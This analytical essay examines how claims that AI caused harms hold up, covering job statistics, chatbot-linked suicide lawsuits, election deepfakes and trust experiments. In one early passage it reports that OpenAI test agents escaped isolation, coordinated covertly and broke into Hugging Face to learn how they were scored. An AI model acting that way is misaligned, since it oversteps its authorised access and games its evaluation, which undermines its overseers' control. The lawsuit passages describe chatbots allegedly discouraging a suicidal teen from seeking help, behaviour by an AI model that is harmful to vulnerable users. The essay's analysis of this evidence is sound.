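The tip also went unnoticed for 81 days. The police had filed it as spam, and would presumably never have learned where it came from if Anthropic had not told them. This incident has unusually good evidence, yet could easily have been missing from every count of AI incidents.

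### Whose failure was the Hugging Face intrusion?

A far more serious incident took place over a few days around the same July date. OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of its AI agents when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored.

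In September, *New Report Alleges That OpenAI's Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (Bolt, 2026), a commentary on the conservative site Townhall, offered a different reading of the incident. Its headline uses the word "alleges" for the report's claim, but its short description presents the claim as fact: the report "reveals" that the incident was "human error, not a rogue AI attack".

There is a good case that people at OpenAI failed, because they ran the test and the isolation they had arranged did not hold. On 16 November California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). This allegation depends on the agents having carried out the attack, so even if OpenAI is at fault, it is still correct to say that the agents did it.

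The word "rogue" adds to the confusion. It can mean that the agents acted outside what their operators had authorised, which METR's findings support. It can also suggest that they had turned against their makers for reasons of their own. A break-in alone isn't enough evidence for that, particularly if the agents were mostly trying to find out how they would be graded. Someone can reasonably reject the second meaning without concluding that the agents' actions were merely a human mistake.

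### From cases to rates

Two mistakes recur in these histories. People who blamed Claude for the deaths in Minab, like the researchers who counted LockBit's attacks, inferred from an organisation's use of AI that AI had caused a particular event, without asking what the AI system did in that event. Amazon and Bolt, and to some extent Semafor's sources, inferred from a person's mistake that AI had not caused an event, although an event can have more than one cause.

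Cases like Minab show how these claims fail, but we can't use them to estimate how often explanations change, since they became well known partly because their explanations changed. Publicity adds another bias, because widely covered cases are checked more thoroughly. A UN mission, Congress and several national newspapers asked questions about Minab for months. When a local paper blames an algorithm for a refused loan, usually nobody returns to check, so readers can't distinguish a wrong explanation from a right one.

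To measure the error rate, researchers would have to select claims before knowing how they turned out. They could take the 148 entries that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026, record what each source claimed about AI's role, and investigate all of the claims a year later. If the evidence had overturned 30 of them, the error rate would be about 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14% to 27% for similar entries. Researchers would also have to report separately the cases where companies or governments withheld the evidence, a group that would still include Minab today. Counting those cases as correct would make the first reports look more reliable than the evidence had shown.

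## Population statistics on jobs, suicide and elections

When a firm decides not to advertise a junior post, nobody can later identify the graduate who would have got it. Case histories are little use for harms like this, which affect a population but have no identifiable victims. Attributing such a harm to AI requires comparing groups of people.

Suppose that firms in a town hire 20% fewer office trainees in the year after they adopt AI. If trainee hiring often swings by 20% from one year to the next, the fall needs no special explanation. That ordinary variation is part of the *base rate*, or how often something happens anyway. If the same firms also hired 15% fewer warehouse trainees, whose work AI barely affects, only 5 points of the fall could be due to AI. The warehouse trainees are the *control group*, which suggests what would have happened without AI. The timing also has to fit.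 If office hiring was already falling behind warehouse hiring by 5 points a year before the firms adopted AI, that trend accounts for the remaining 5 points.

### The reasons employers give for layoffs

The most quoted figures on AI and jobs involve no comparison. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, adds up the job cuts that American employers announce and sorts them by the reason given. BenefitsPRO (2025) reported that employers announced 1,170,821 cuts from January to November 2025 and cited AI for 54,694 of them, less than 5%. Employers attributed far more to closing stores, units or departments (178,531) and to restructuring (128,255). By March 2026 AI had become the most common reason, with 15,341 cuts, a quarter of that month's total, according to Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*.

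Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025) counts the job cuts that employers attributed to AI. In three consecutive sentences of the report, AI "was cited for" 6,280 cuts in November, "is responsible for" 54,694 that year and "has led to" 71,683 since 2023. Only "was cited for" describes the data accurately, because the other two phrases present employers' stated reasons as established causes.

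Like Oxford Economics, the French Treasury (DG Trésor) suspects that some employers blame AI for job cuts made for other reasons, although it also attributes some redundancies in finance and IT to AI. The jump from 5% to 25% could therefore mean that AI was replacing more people, or that blaming AI had become more acceptable. A company that cuts staff to pay for data centres can also truthfully cite AI, even if no software has taken over anyone's work.

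The counts can also be too low. An employer that has replaced people with software may call it restructuring. The counts cover only announced cuts, while American employers lay off or discharge well over a million people in an ordinary month. They also omit people whom firms would have hired without AI, and the better studies find the largest changes in hiring.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

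Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. They ranked occupations by how far a language model could take over their tasks, then tracked employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other occupations (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

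Older workers provide a second control group. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the same occupations grew by about 10%. It should have fallen too if exposed industries had simply been doing badly. The study's best evidence that AI itself contributed is that young people's employment fell most where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, and did not fall in the same way where they mainly use it to assist their own work.

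Firms hired fewer young workers into exposed occupations, and almost none of the gap came from firing. Young workers already in those occupations left or lost their jobs less often than before.

The timing is less clear, because exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. Iscenko and Millet (2026), replying to an earlier version of the study, called its diagnosis "flawed". Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that by November 2022 the exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position, so the later decline was more than a return to normal. The gap also kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. I find this fairly convincing evidence against interest rates as the explanation, and adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to them hardly changes the result.

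Education is harder to account for. The researchers found that young workers' employment growth was about 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation halved the difference to 9 points. Also controlling for interest rates and remote work reduced it to 8, with a 95% confidence interval from 19 points lower to 3 points higher. Something other than AI may therefore have hurt the market for new graduates, who tend to enter exposed occupations. But if AI is good at the work that graduates do, comparing only occupations with similar shares of graduates removes part of AI's own effect. The researchers also found a similar divergence among jobs that do not require a degree, which is some evidence against the graduate explanation.

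The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP sample, which over-represents large firms and exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their findings are descriptive and do not estimate a causal effect of AI, although their subtitle refers to AI's "Employment Effects".

Their successive headline figures are also easy to misread. They reported a gap of 13% using data up to July 2025, then 16%, and now 19%, but they calculated the first two differently, adjusting for shocks to individual firms. By the current measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it has grown by 4 points rather than 6.

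### France and Canada

*Generative AI* (October 2026), a study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found a similar pattern in hiring on permanent contracts, the most secure kind of job in France. According to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026), the study covered more than 1,500 occupations. Since November 2022, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 had fallen by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed. The 20.8-point gap shrank with age, to 3.8 points among older workers.

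Yet total employment did not differ significantly between firms that reported intensive use of AI and other firms. Both findings can be true because contract terminations fell too. If a firm of 100 people normally hires 20 people and loses 20 each year, and both numbers drop to 15, it still has 100 employees but has hired five fewer people.

*Alerte sur l'emploi des jeunes* (Rahmoune, 2026), an article on a French technology site, ran under a headline stating that AI had "destroyed" 75,000 permanent contracts a year. Contracts that were never signed are not destroyed jobs, particularly when fewer people are leaving and firms have fewer posts to fill. The comparison between occupations also doesn't show that AI caused the whole difference.

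Canadian studies mostly do not show that AI has reduced employment. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* describes a Statistics Canada study from November 2026. Head Topics' report on the same study adds that hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. As with the warehouse trainees, a fall in both groups suggests a common cause. Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found in an earlier study for the agency, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, that employment had generally grown between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of exposure to AI. They could not tell whether recent trends reflected AI, adjustment after the pandemic, rapid population change or the trade dispute with the United States.

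Almost 90% of Canadian firms that adopted AI reported no change in employment, according to Signal49's *AI on the Horizon*. But the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had more trouble getting work in occupations highly exposed to AI than in others, while rates of leaving or losing a job stayed about equal. The Bank measured this change from 2019, so AI may explain only part of it.

| Study | Comparison | Result |
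|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, US | Employment at ages 22–25 in more and less exposed occupations | 19% below keeping pace |
| Bergeaud and colleagues, France | Permanent hires at ages 21–29 in the most and least exposed occupations | Down 28.3% and 7.5% |
| Bergeaud and colleagues, France | Total employment at firms with intensive AI use and at other firms | No significant difference |
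| Mehdi and Frenette, Canada | Employment in occupations with different exposure to AI | Generally grew regardless |

These results conflict less than the headlines suggest, because the researchers measured different things. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the more exposed occupations in 2022. A 19% shortfall among those exposed young workers is about 1% of all employment (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.19). Researchers who looked only at total employment could easily miss it, and most managers would truthfully report no change.

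A gap between two groups can also exaggerate the total loss. If ten graduates fail to get programming jobs and work in restaurants instead, programming employment falls by ten and restaurant employment rises by ten, a gap of twenty, although nobody is out of work. Something like this may have happened in the American data, where total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%.

Some real differences between countries probably remain, since Canada had its own trade and population shocks. Still, the American and French studies make it plausible that AI has contributed to weaker hiring of young people in exposed occupations. A policy brief from Stanford's SIEPR notes similar findings by other researchers in the United States and Britain. None of these studies supports the claim that AI has caused mass layoffs.

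### Suicides after conversations with chatbots

Employment researchers have millions of payroll records. For suicide, the public evidence consists mainly of lawsuits about individual deaths.

Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI in a Florida federal court in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died that February after months of conversations with a chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones*. The complaint in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* alleges that the company designed an addictive product without adequate protection for children, that the chatbot drew him into sexual conversations, and that in their last exchange it urged him to "come home" to it. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The company and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026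 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury considered whether the chatbot had caused his death.

Adam Raine's parents filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in a California state court in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with their son, about six times as often as he did, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without anyone stepping in. In an amended complaint, they accuse the company of relaxing its rules on such conversations before he died. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The case has apparently not reached a verdict.

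More families have sued since, and each new case can look like further proof that chatbots cause suicides. To judge that, we need to know how many users would have died by suicide anyway. ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users at the end of 2025, and the worldwide suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year:

850,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 76,500 deaths a year

76,500 / 52 = about 1,470 deaths a week

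If ChatGPT had no effect on suicide risk and its users died by suicide at the same rate as the world population, about 1,470 of them would still do so every week. The figure is rough because users differ from the world population in age, sex and country. But even if it is off by a factor of two, journalists and lawyers could find hundreds of new cases every week in which someone used ChatGPT and then died by suicide. A person's use of ChatGPT is therefore weak evidence that it contributed to their death.

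Finding that they had *discussed suicide* with the chatbot is stronger evidence, but weaker than it seems, because suicidal people are more likely to bring up the subject. Suppose that the 0.15% of weekly users who, by OpenAI's estimate, show explicit signs of suicidal intent are 50 times as likely as the average user to die by suicide that week, only because they were already in danger. They would then account for about 110 of the 1,470 deaths (1,470 × 0.0015 × 50). The 50 is invented, but with any large multiplier we should expect many such transcripts even if chatbots are harmless.

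None of this shows that chatbots are harmless. If about 18% of those users are American, and the American suicide rate is about 14 per 100,000, roughly 21,400 American users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. If it raised their risk by 5%, there would be more than 1,000 additional deaths a year, which would be easy to miss in national statistics. American suicides rose by about 2,000 between 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A company that cites flat national suicide figures in its defence is making the same kind of mistake as a campaigner who counts users' deaths, because neither figure shows whether the chatbot had an effect.

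The companies could run a much better comparison, because they often release updates to some users before others. If OpenAI gave a new safeguard to a randomly chosen half of its users first, it could check whether they later showed fewer signs of suicidal intent than the other half. This would measure the effect of the safeguard, not of the whole chatbot, and signs of intent are an imperfect stand-in for deaths, but the two groups would be comparable.

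### What a transcript can show

The base rate of suicide describes users in general, but a transcript can provide strong evidence about one of them. In 2017 a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter over her boyfriend's suicide. He had begun an attempt and then stopped, and she told him to go through with it. The judge did not need population statistics on suicide, because the sequence of events showed that the boyfriend had changed his mind until she intervened.

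Lawyers can look for similar moments in conversations with a chatbot. According to the Raine complaint, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave something out so that his family would find it and try to stop him, and ChatGPT urged him not to leave it out. If the full transcript confirms this, ChatGPT discouraged a step that might have saved his life. A chatbot can also supply information that the person lacked, or talk them out of telling a parent. Each of these would be much better evidence that a chatbot contributed to a suicide than hours of use or how often the word "suicide" appears.

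A transcript still can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. OpenAI argues that the complaint quotes Adam's conversations selectively, and says it has given the court the full transcripts under seal. The parents' account and OpenAI's point about referrals to help could both be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and then give disastrous advice. A jury would have to read the exchanges in order, alongside evidence about Adam's life before he used ChatGPT.

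Even a convincing transcript proves something about only one death. Lawyers choose strong cases, and people whom a chatbot talked out of suicide have no reason to sue, so the lawsuits cannot show whether chatbots cause more suicides than they prevent.

### Deepfakes and elections

Elections offer even less to compare, because each happens once. Two days before Slovakia voted in September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which the liberal leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party had been close to first place in the polls but lost by about five points. The recording may have lost him votes, but the result cannot show how many, because polls often miss by several points without any deepfake and the same election cannot be observed without the recording. Some commentators nevertheless concluded that a deepfake had swung the election.

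The case added to expectations of a crisis in 2024, when more than 60 countries held national elections. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, partly because of AI. That month, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a fake Joe Biden told them not to vote in the state's primary.

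At the end of the year, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, an audit of every case in a database that the magazine WIRED had compiled from elections around the world. Half of the 78 cases involved no intent to deceive. For example, candidates used AI to translate speeches, and Venezuelan journalists used AI newsreaders to avoid government retaliation. For each deceptive case, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that similar content would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. One video that WIRED had listed as AI-generated actually featured a hired actor. Meta separately reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms around major elections that year.

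The audit is good evidence against the claim that deepfakes overwhelmed voters in 2024, but its argument about cost is weaker than it appears. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, commissioned the New Hampshire calls, and a magician made the recording for $150, reportedly in under 20 minutes. Kramer could have hired an impressionist instead, but that doesn't show that he would have. Amazon's claim that any tool could have caused its outage has the same weakness. The 78 cases also came from a database that relies on people noticing and reporting fakes, so it probably missed recordings shared in private messages.

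By the American midterms of November 2026, AI had become an ordinary campaign tool. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026) reports that this spending was over 3,000 times the 2024 amount, and that Republican-affiliated groups ran about 90% of the ads. An October article in Fortune describes uses ranging from substitutes for stock footage to a fabricated monologue by a Texas Senate candidate. By then, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70% of them did not disclose its use.

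The use of AI in elections did not stay marginal after 2024, but the spending doesn't show what effect it had. Campaigns would otherwise have spent much of the $187 million on conventional advertising, so AI ads should usually be compared with ordinary ads rather than with no ads. Comparing places with and without AI ads would also mislead, because campaigns concentrate their money on close races. One party was behind 90% of the ads, so any effect of AI would also be hard to separate from how well that party did overall.

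Researchers could instead randomly assign voters to see either a deepfake or a conventional attack ad that makes the same accusation, and ask how they intend to vote. If the deepfake changed the voting intentions of 3% of its viewers and the conventional ad changed those of 2%, AI would account for one percentage point of the deepfake's effect. To estimate how many votes AI changed, researchers would also need to know how many people saw the deepfake during the campaign and how long the effect lasted.

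## Experiments on overstated, hedged and corrected claims

Researchers can easily randomise what people read to test how overstatement affects credibility, whereas they cannot rerun an election to measure a deepfake's effect. They can show one group an overstated claim and another a cautious one, reveal that both were wrong, and ask how far each group still believes the speaker. Psychologists have run such experiments with trial witnesses, vaccine announcements and weather forecasts, and a few researchers have begun to test messages about AI. The results bear mostly on the third premise of the over-attribution argument, that people are less ready to believe those who warn about AI after an exaggeration is exposed.

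### Confident witnesses who turn out to be wrong

In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) had students read a courtroom transcript in which the key witness was either certain or unsure of his testimony. *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) reports that 48 students each read one of four versions. In half of the versions, the witness made a mistake, putting a thief's departure an hour and a half earlier than the victim did. Students found the certain witness more credible than the unsure one when the testimony contained no mistake, but less credible when it did.

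That is only about 12 students per version. In a second experiment, 103 participants compared two witnesses to a car accident who contradicted each other. Participants then learned that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, though only one had been sure of it. Jarrett reports that the unsure witness ended up more credible, but Lebensfeld's (2022) master's thesis, *Do Evaluators of Eyewitness Evidence Believe Highly Confident Eyewitnesses are Poorly Calibrated*, describes the two as about equal. In both accounts, the confident witness lost more credibility.

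The researchers explain this by *calibration*, or how well a speaker's confidence matches their accuracy. Someone who is sure and wrong has shown that their confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. In 2008 MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney refined the idea with two further experiments, concluding that credibility depends on whether speakers had good reason to believe what they said. In one, both witnesses identified the wrong man as a passenger. When participants then learned that the man had an identical twin, the confident witness regained the credibility he had lost.

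In *Speaker trustworthiness*, Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023) repeated the twin experiment online with 108 people. They gave another 109 people a new version in which both witnesses identified the right man, but security footage showed that they could not have seen his face and had been right by luck. Participants rated each witness's credibility from 1 to 6 at three points.

| What participants knew | Confident witness | Cautious witness |
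|---|---|---|
| *Twin version:* testimony only | 4.38 | 3.79 |
| Both identified the wrong man | 2.67 | 4.10 |
| He had an identical twin | 4.07 | 3.94 |
| *Lucky version:* testimony only | 4.42 | 4.03 |
| Both identified the right man | 4.79 | 4.10 |
| Neither could have seen his face | 3.43 | 3.94 |

The confident witness lost 1.71 points when participants learned of his mistake and regained 1.40 when they heard about the twin. In the lucky version he lost 1.36 points even though he was right. People apparently judge a confident claim partly by the evidence behind it, and that evidence also distinguishes over-attribution from an honest mistake. The Truthdig columnist who blamed Maven for the Minab strike, mainly because officials would not discuss it, resembles the lucky witness. Later reporting supported the guess, but a reader who knew how little evidence the columnist had might still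 trust the next column less.

The table also shows why exaggeration can benefit a speaker. The confident witness leads by 0.59 points before anyone discovers the mistake and trails by 1.43 afterwards. If real audiences reacted the same way, someone making a mistaken claim would do better on average by sounding certain, as long as fewer than about 29% of listeners learned of the mistake (0.59 / (0.59 + 1.43)). The share is probably lower than that for many mistaken claims about AI, because few people go back to check them.

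The pattern is better established than its explanation. Lebensfeld found, as expected, that news of poor viewing conditions hurt the credibility of confident witnesses more than that of moderately confident ones, but found no evidence that calibration was the reason. The attempt to change how well calibrated the witnesses seemed may have failed.

### Sounding sure without saying so

Some confident people are not penalized when they fail. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, asked 444 people online to choose a partner for a game of guessing emotions from photographs, with a $50 prize draw at stake. Half read two candidates' comments on a practice round. One candidate was confident of having beaten the vast majority of people, and the other expected to have scored below average. The other half watched videos in which the candidates talked only about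 their backgrounds, one sprawling in his seat and speaking firmly, the other hunched and timid. Everyone then learned that both candidates had scored below average.

The share choosing the confident candidate fell from 68% to 40% among people who had read the statements, but only from 69% to 67% among those who had watched the videos. In a replication with 201 people, it fell from 59% to 36% among readers and from 69% to 66% among viewers. The pattern also held in a version with female candidates, which had 311 participants.

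Tenney and colleagues attribute the difference to plausible deniability. People can check a boast against a score, but a confident posture usually isn't tied to a specific claim. When a speaker's manner clearly referred to a checkable claim, the penalty returned.

Writers can also imply a cause without stating it. The headline "Teenager dies after months of talking to chatbot" states only that a chatbot was involved, but many readers will infer that it caused the death. Pozzi and Mazzarella cite earlier research in which speakers who committed themselves to a false message lost more credibility than those who had not, and they describe insinuation as one way to avoid that commitment. A writer who uses this headline may therefore risk less credibility than one who writes that the chatbot killed the teenager, even if both leave readers with the same false belief.

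Trusting people less because they are overconfident also takes attention. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults discredited poorly calibrated informants but five- and six-year-olds did not, and adults doing a second task at the same time judged more like the children. Someone reading the news on a phone may be closer to the distracted adults than to a juror. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* found that people adjust for an adviser's habitual overconfidence, but much less than they should.

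### Ranges and vague words

Experts can admit uncertainty instead of overstating their claims, but they often fear that this will also make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested that fear in five experiments with almost 5,800 people. One was a preregistered replication with a national sample, and another took place on the BBC News website. The topics included unemployment, immigration and global warming.

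The researchers compared numerical and verbal ways of expressing uncertainty. A hospital might report that its scheduling tool delayed 300 scans, with a range of "between 250 and 350", or that it delayed "about 300, though the true number could be higher or lower". Participants noticed the uncertainty in both cases. Trust in the number and in its source fell only slightly, and mostly with the verbal form. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* concludes that a numerical range makes people less confident in the figure, as it should, without making them distrust whoever supplied it.

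*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result for Covid-19 statistics. In the first study, with 10,519 people in several countries, giving a numerical range slightly lowered trust in the number and did not affect trust in the source.

These experiments measured trust before any claim had been contradicted. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, added evidence that contradicted the original claim. In November 2020 they asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a Covid-19 vaccine. Half read that it was 60% effective and that restrictions would end. The others read that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and that restrictions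 might end. Both groups then read that the most reliable research put the vaccine's effectiveness nearer 40%.

At first, people who read the certain announcement and people who read the hedged one trusted the representative equally. After the contradiction, readers of the certain version trusted the representative less, with a Cohen's *d* of 0.34. Cohen's *d* is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. Here it means that about 63% of readers of the certain version trusted the representative less than the average reader of the hedged version did. Willingness to be vaccinated also fell further among readers of the certain version, though the final gap between the groups was small (*d* = 0.20) and could have been chance.

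Trust fell in both groups, but it fell less when the announcement was hedged. The contradiction had a much larger effect than the wording. Partial eta-squared, which measures how much variation a factor explains, was 0.37 for the contradiction and 0.03 for the difference that wording made to the fall. It is unclear which part of the hedged announcement helped, because it contained a range, an explanation and weaker promises, and its lowest figure was closer to 40% than the certain version's 60% was.

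Batteux and colleagues cite earlier studies with mixed results. After a terrorist attack, people found intelligence forecasters more credible if the forecasters had admitted uncertainty, but a study of geological forecasts found no such difference. Investors thought less of financial forecasters who had been wrong without acknowledging uncertainty, but did not move their money. In an earlier vaccine experiment, very vague wording ("we are not sure exactly how effective it will be") lowered trust from the outset, along with willingness to be vaccinated.

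*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about Covid-19 vaccines. Almost 35% reported that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those, about 91% blamed messages they could not understand and about 61% felt that key information was missing. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people can misjudge why their opinions changed and hesitant people had a reason to blame the scientists and politicians.

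These results suggest that attribution claims are better made with a stated range than with a vague disclaimer. "The tool raised the risk of a missed scan by between 10% and 60%" should damage its author's credibility less than "AI may have played some role", and it gives the reader more information. The data needed for such a range rarely exist for AI.

### False alarms on icy roads

Even a hedged warning can turn out to be a false alarm. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) studied repeated false alarms with 354 University of Washington students. On each of many simulated nights, students saw a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid, then chose whether to pay for salting a town's roads or risk a larger penalty if the roads froze.

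Even the best advice in such a game will often be wrong. If salting costs a sixth as much as an untreated freeze, it pays to salt whenever the chance of freezing exceeds about 17%, so temperatures may stay above freezing on most nights when the town salts. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, the economically appropriate advice produced 29 false alarms in 45 recommendations to salt (64%), and a more cautious version produced 38 false alarms in 56 (68%).

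Students who received the more cautious advice followed it less often, trusted it less and made worse decisions. The effect was moderate, but so was the change in the advice, which consisted of eleven extra recommendations that caught two more freezes and produced nine more false alarms. Cutting false alarms slightly below the appropriate level did not make students noticeably more compliant. Stating the probability of freezing improved compliance and the quality of decisions.

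A stated probability presumably helps because students can see that a warm night doesn't make a 30% forecast of freezing wrong. The same reasoning applies to a campaigner who warns of an AI disaster, but students in this game got feedback every few seconds, and forecasters already knew how often it froze after a 30% forecast. There is separate evidence on whether people outside the laboratory stop responding to real alarms.

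### Alarming messages about the climate

An accurate message can frighten people so much that they reject it. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer proposed in 2011 that dire warnings about global warming threaten the belief that the world is just, and that people protect this belief by doubting the warning. In their first experiment, 97 students read an article about warming that ended by describing either devastation or possible solutions. After the devastating ending, students who believed strongly in a just world became more sceptical about warming, while the hopeful ending reduced scepticism. In the second, 45 people unscrambled sentences that suggested the world was either just or unjust, then watched frightening videos about the climate. Those given the "just" sentences were more sceptical than the others and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

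Both samples were small, particularly for a claim that one group reacts differently from another. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested alarming content on a far larger scale, as one of 11 approaches that experts had suggested. According to *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*, 83,927 people in 63 countries signed up between July 2022 and July 2023, and 59,508 of them were eligible.

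The alarming message increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12%, more than any other message. Other messages produced the largest gains in belief and in support for climate policy, but these were only 2% to 3%. The researchers also measured effort by letting participants have real trees planted if they did the tedious work of going through pages of numbers and picking out those that fitted a rule. None of the 11 approaches increased the number of trees planted, and several reduced it.

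An organisation that tracks only shares would therefore conclude that alarm works very well. The effects were also largely limited to people who were not already sceptical about climate change. The test did not exactly replicate Feinberg and Willer, who were interested in beliefs about fairness, so it neither confirms nor refutes their explanation. It does suggest that how well alarm appears to work depends heavily on which response researchers measure.

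### Linking a disaster to warming

Attributing a disaster to climate change is the closest climate parallel to blaming AI for a harm. In 2016 Daniel Chapman and Brian Lickel published two experiments, with 211 and 210 participants, in which people read an article about a famine after a severe drought. One version attributed the drought to climate change and the other did not mention climate change. Participants who were sceptical of climate change found more reasons not to help the victims after reading the first version.

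Graham Dixon and colleagues reported in 2019 that messages emphasising the role of climate change in recent disasters met resistance from American Republicans. Even a correct attribution can lose credibility with people who distrust its political implications, so advocates cannot tell from hostile reactions like these whether a claim was exaggerated.

Survey results are more favourable, although they cannot show causation. In a 2025 study of 71,922 people in 68 countries, Viktoria Cologna and colleagues found that people who attributed extreme weather to climate change were more likely to support climate policies. Exposure to extreme weather was less strongly related to support. Attribution statements may win support, but people who already favour climate policy may also be quicker to attribute a flood to climate change. The experiments on famine and disasters avoid this problem by assigning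 the explanation at random.

AI did not divide Americans by party the way climate change did when these experiments took place, so the political results may not apply well to AI. The underlying mechanism could still operate across divisions other than party. For example, a software engineer who relies on a coding agent and an illustrator who has lost commissions may judge the same claim that AI caused a harm very differently.

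### When the source corrects itself

A critic may expose an exaggeration, or its author may withdraw it. Julia Freitag, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues studied mistaken news reports and their retractions in *The Corrections Dilemma*, published in 2023. People who saw a correction had more accurate beliefs about the event than people who saw only the mistake, but they trusted the outlet less.

Comparing outlets that correct a mistake with outlets that say nothing can exaggerate how much trust a correction loses. An outlet that says nothing keeps its readers' trust only until somebody else points out the mistake, so it is more useful to compare correcting a claim with having a critic expose it. Charles Ebersole, Jordan Axt and Brian Nosek came closer to this comparison in 2016, when they asked 4,786 American adults about scientists whose findings had failed to replicate. The scientists' reputations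 depended more on how they went about their work and responded to the new evidence than on whether the original finding was true.

MIT's business school removed the paper on AI and ransomware from its website, and one of the authors said its main points still stood. Ebersole's results suggest that saying plainly that the 80% figure was unsupported might have done more for the authors' reputations. But his participants judged hypothetical scientists, whom people may expect to change their minds. Advocates or security vendors may get less credit for changing theirs.

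### Alarming messages about AI

Research on messages about AI has mostly studied how alarm affects public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the common complaint that stories about human extinction distract people from harms that AI is already causing. They ran three preregistered experiments in 2024, with 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 participants, all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second. Each participant saw five headlines about existential risks, five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, five about benefits, or no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing consistent between groups.

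The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Results for immediate harms were less consistent. In the first experiment, the headlines raised AI's perceived capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points. In the second, they lowered the perceived impact of those harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, as the complaint predicts, but this result narrowly missed significance after adjustment for the number of hypotheses tested (*p* = 0.051). In the third, the estimate was slightly positive, at 0.11.

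The evidence is therefore against a large distraction effect on public concern. People in every group also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. But much of the original complaint was about politicians, researchers and funders, who have limited time and money, and Hoes and Gilardi did not test for distraction among them. A regulator with ten staff may have to choose between working on extinction risk and working on deepfakes, even though a voter can worry about both.

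*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested more alarming text. Of the 815 American participants who passed the reading tests, 97 read excerpts about catastrophic risks, including one that compared AI with nuclear weapons. These readers became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The Bayes factor for the first change was about 147,000, meaning that the data were that many times more probable if opinions had shifted than if they had not. For the second it was 37. Readers did not change how much responsibility they gave users and developers for harms caused with AI.

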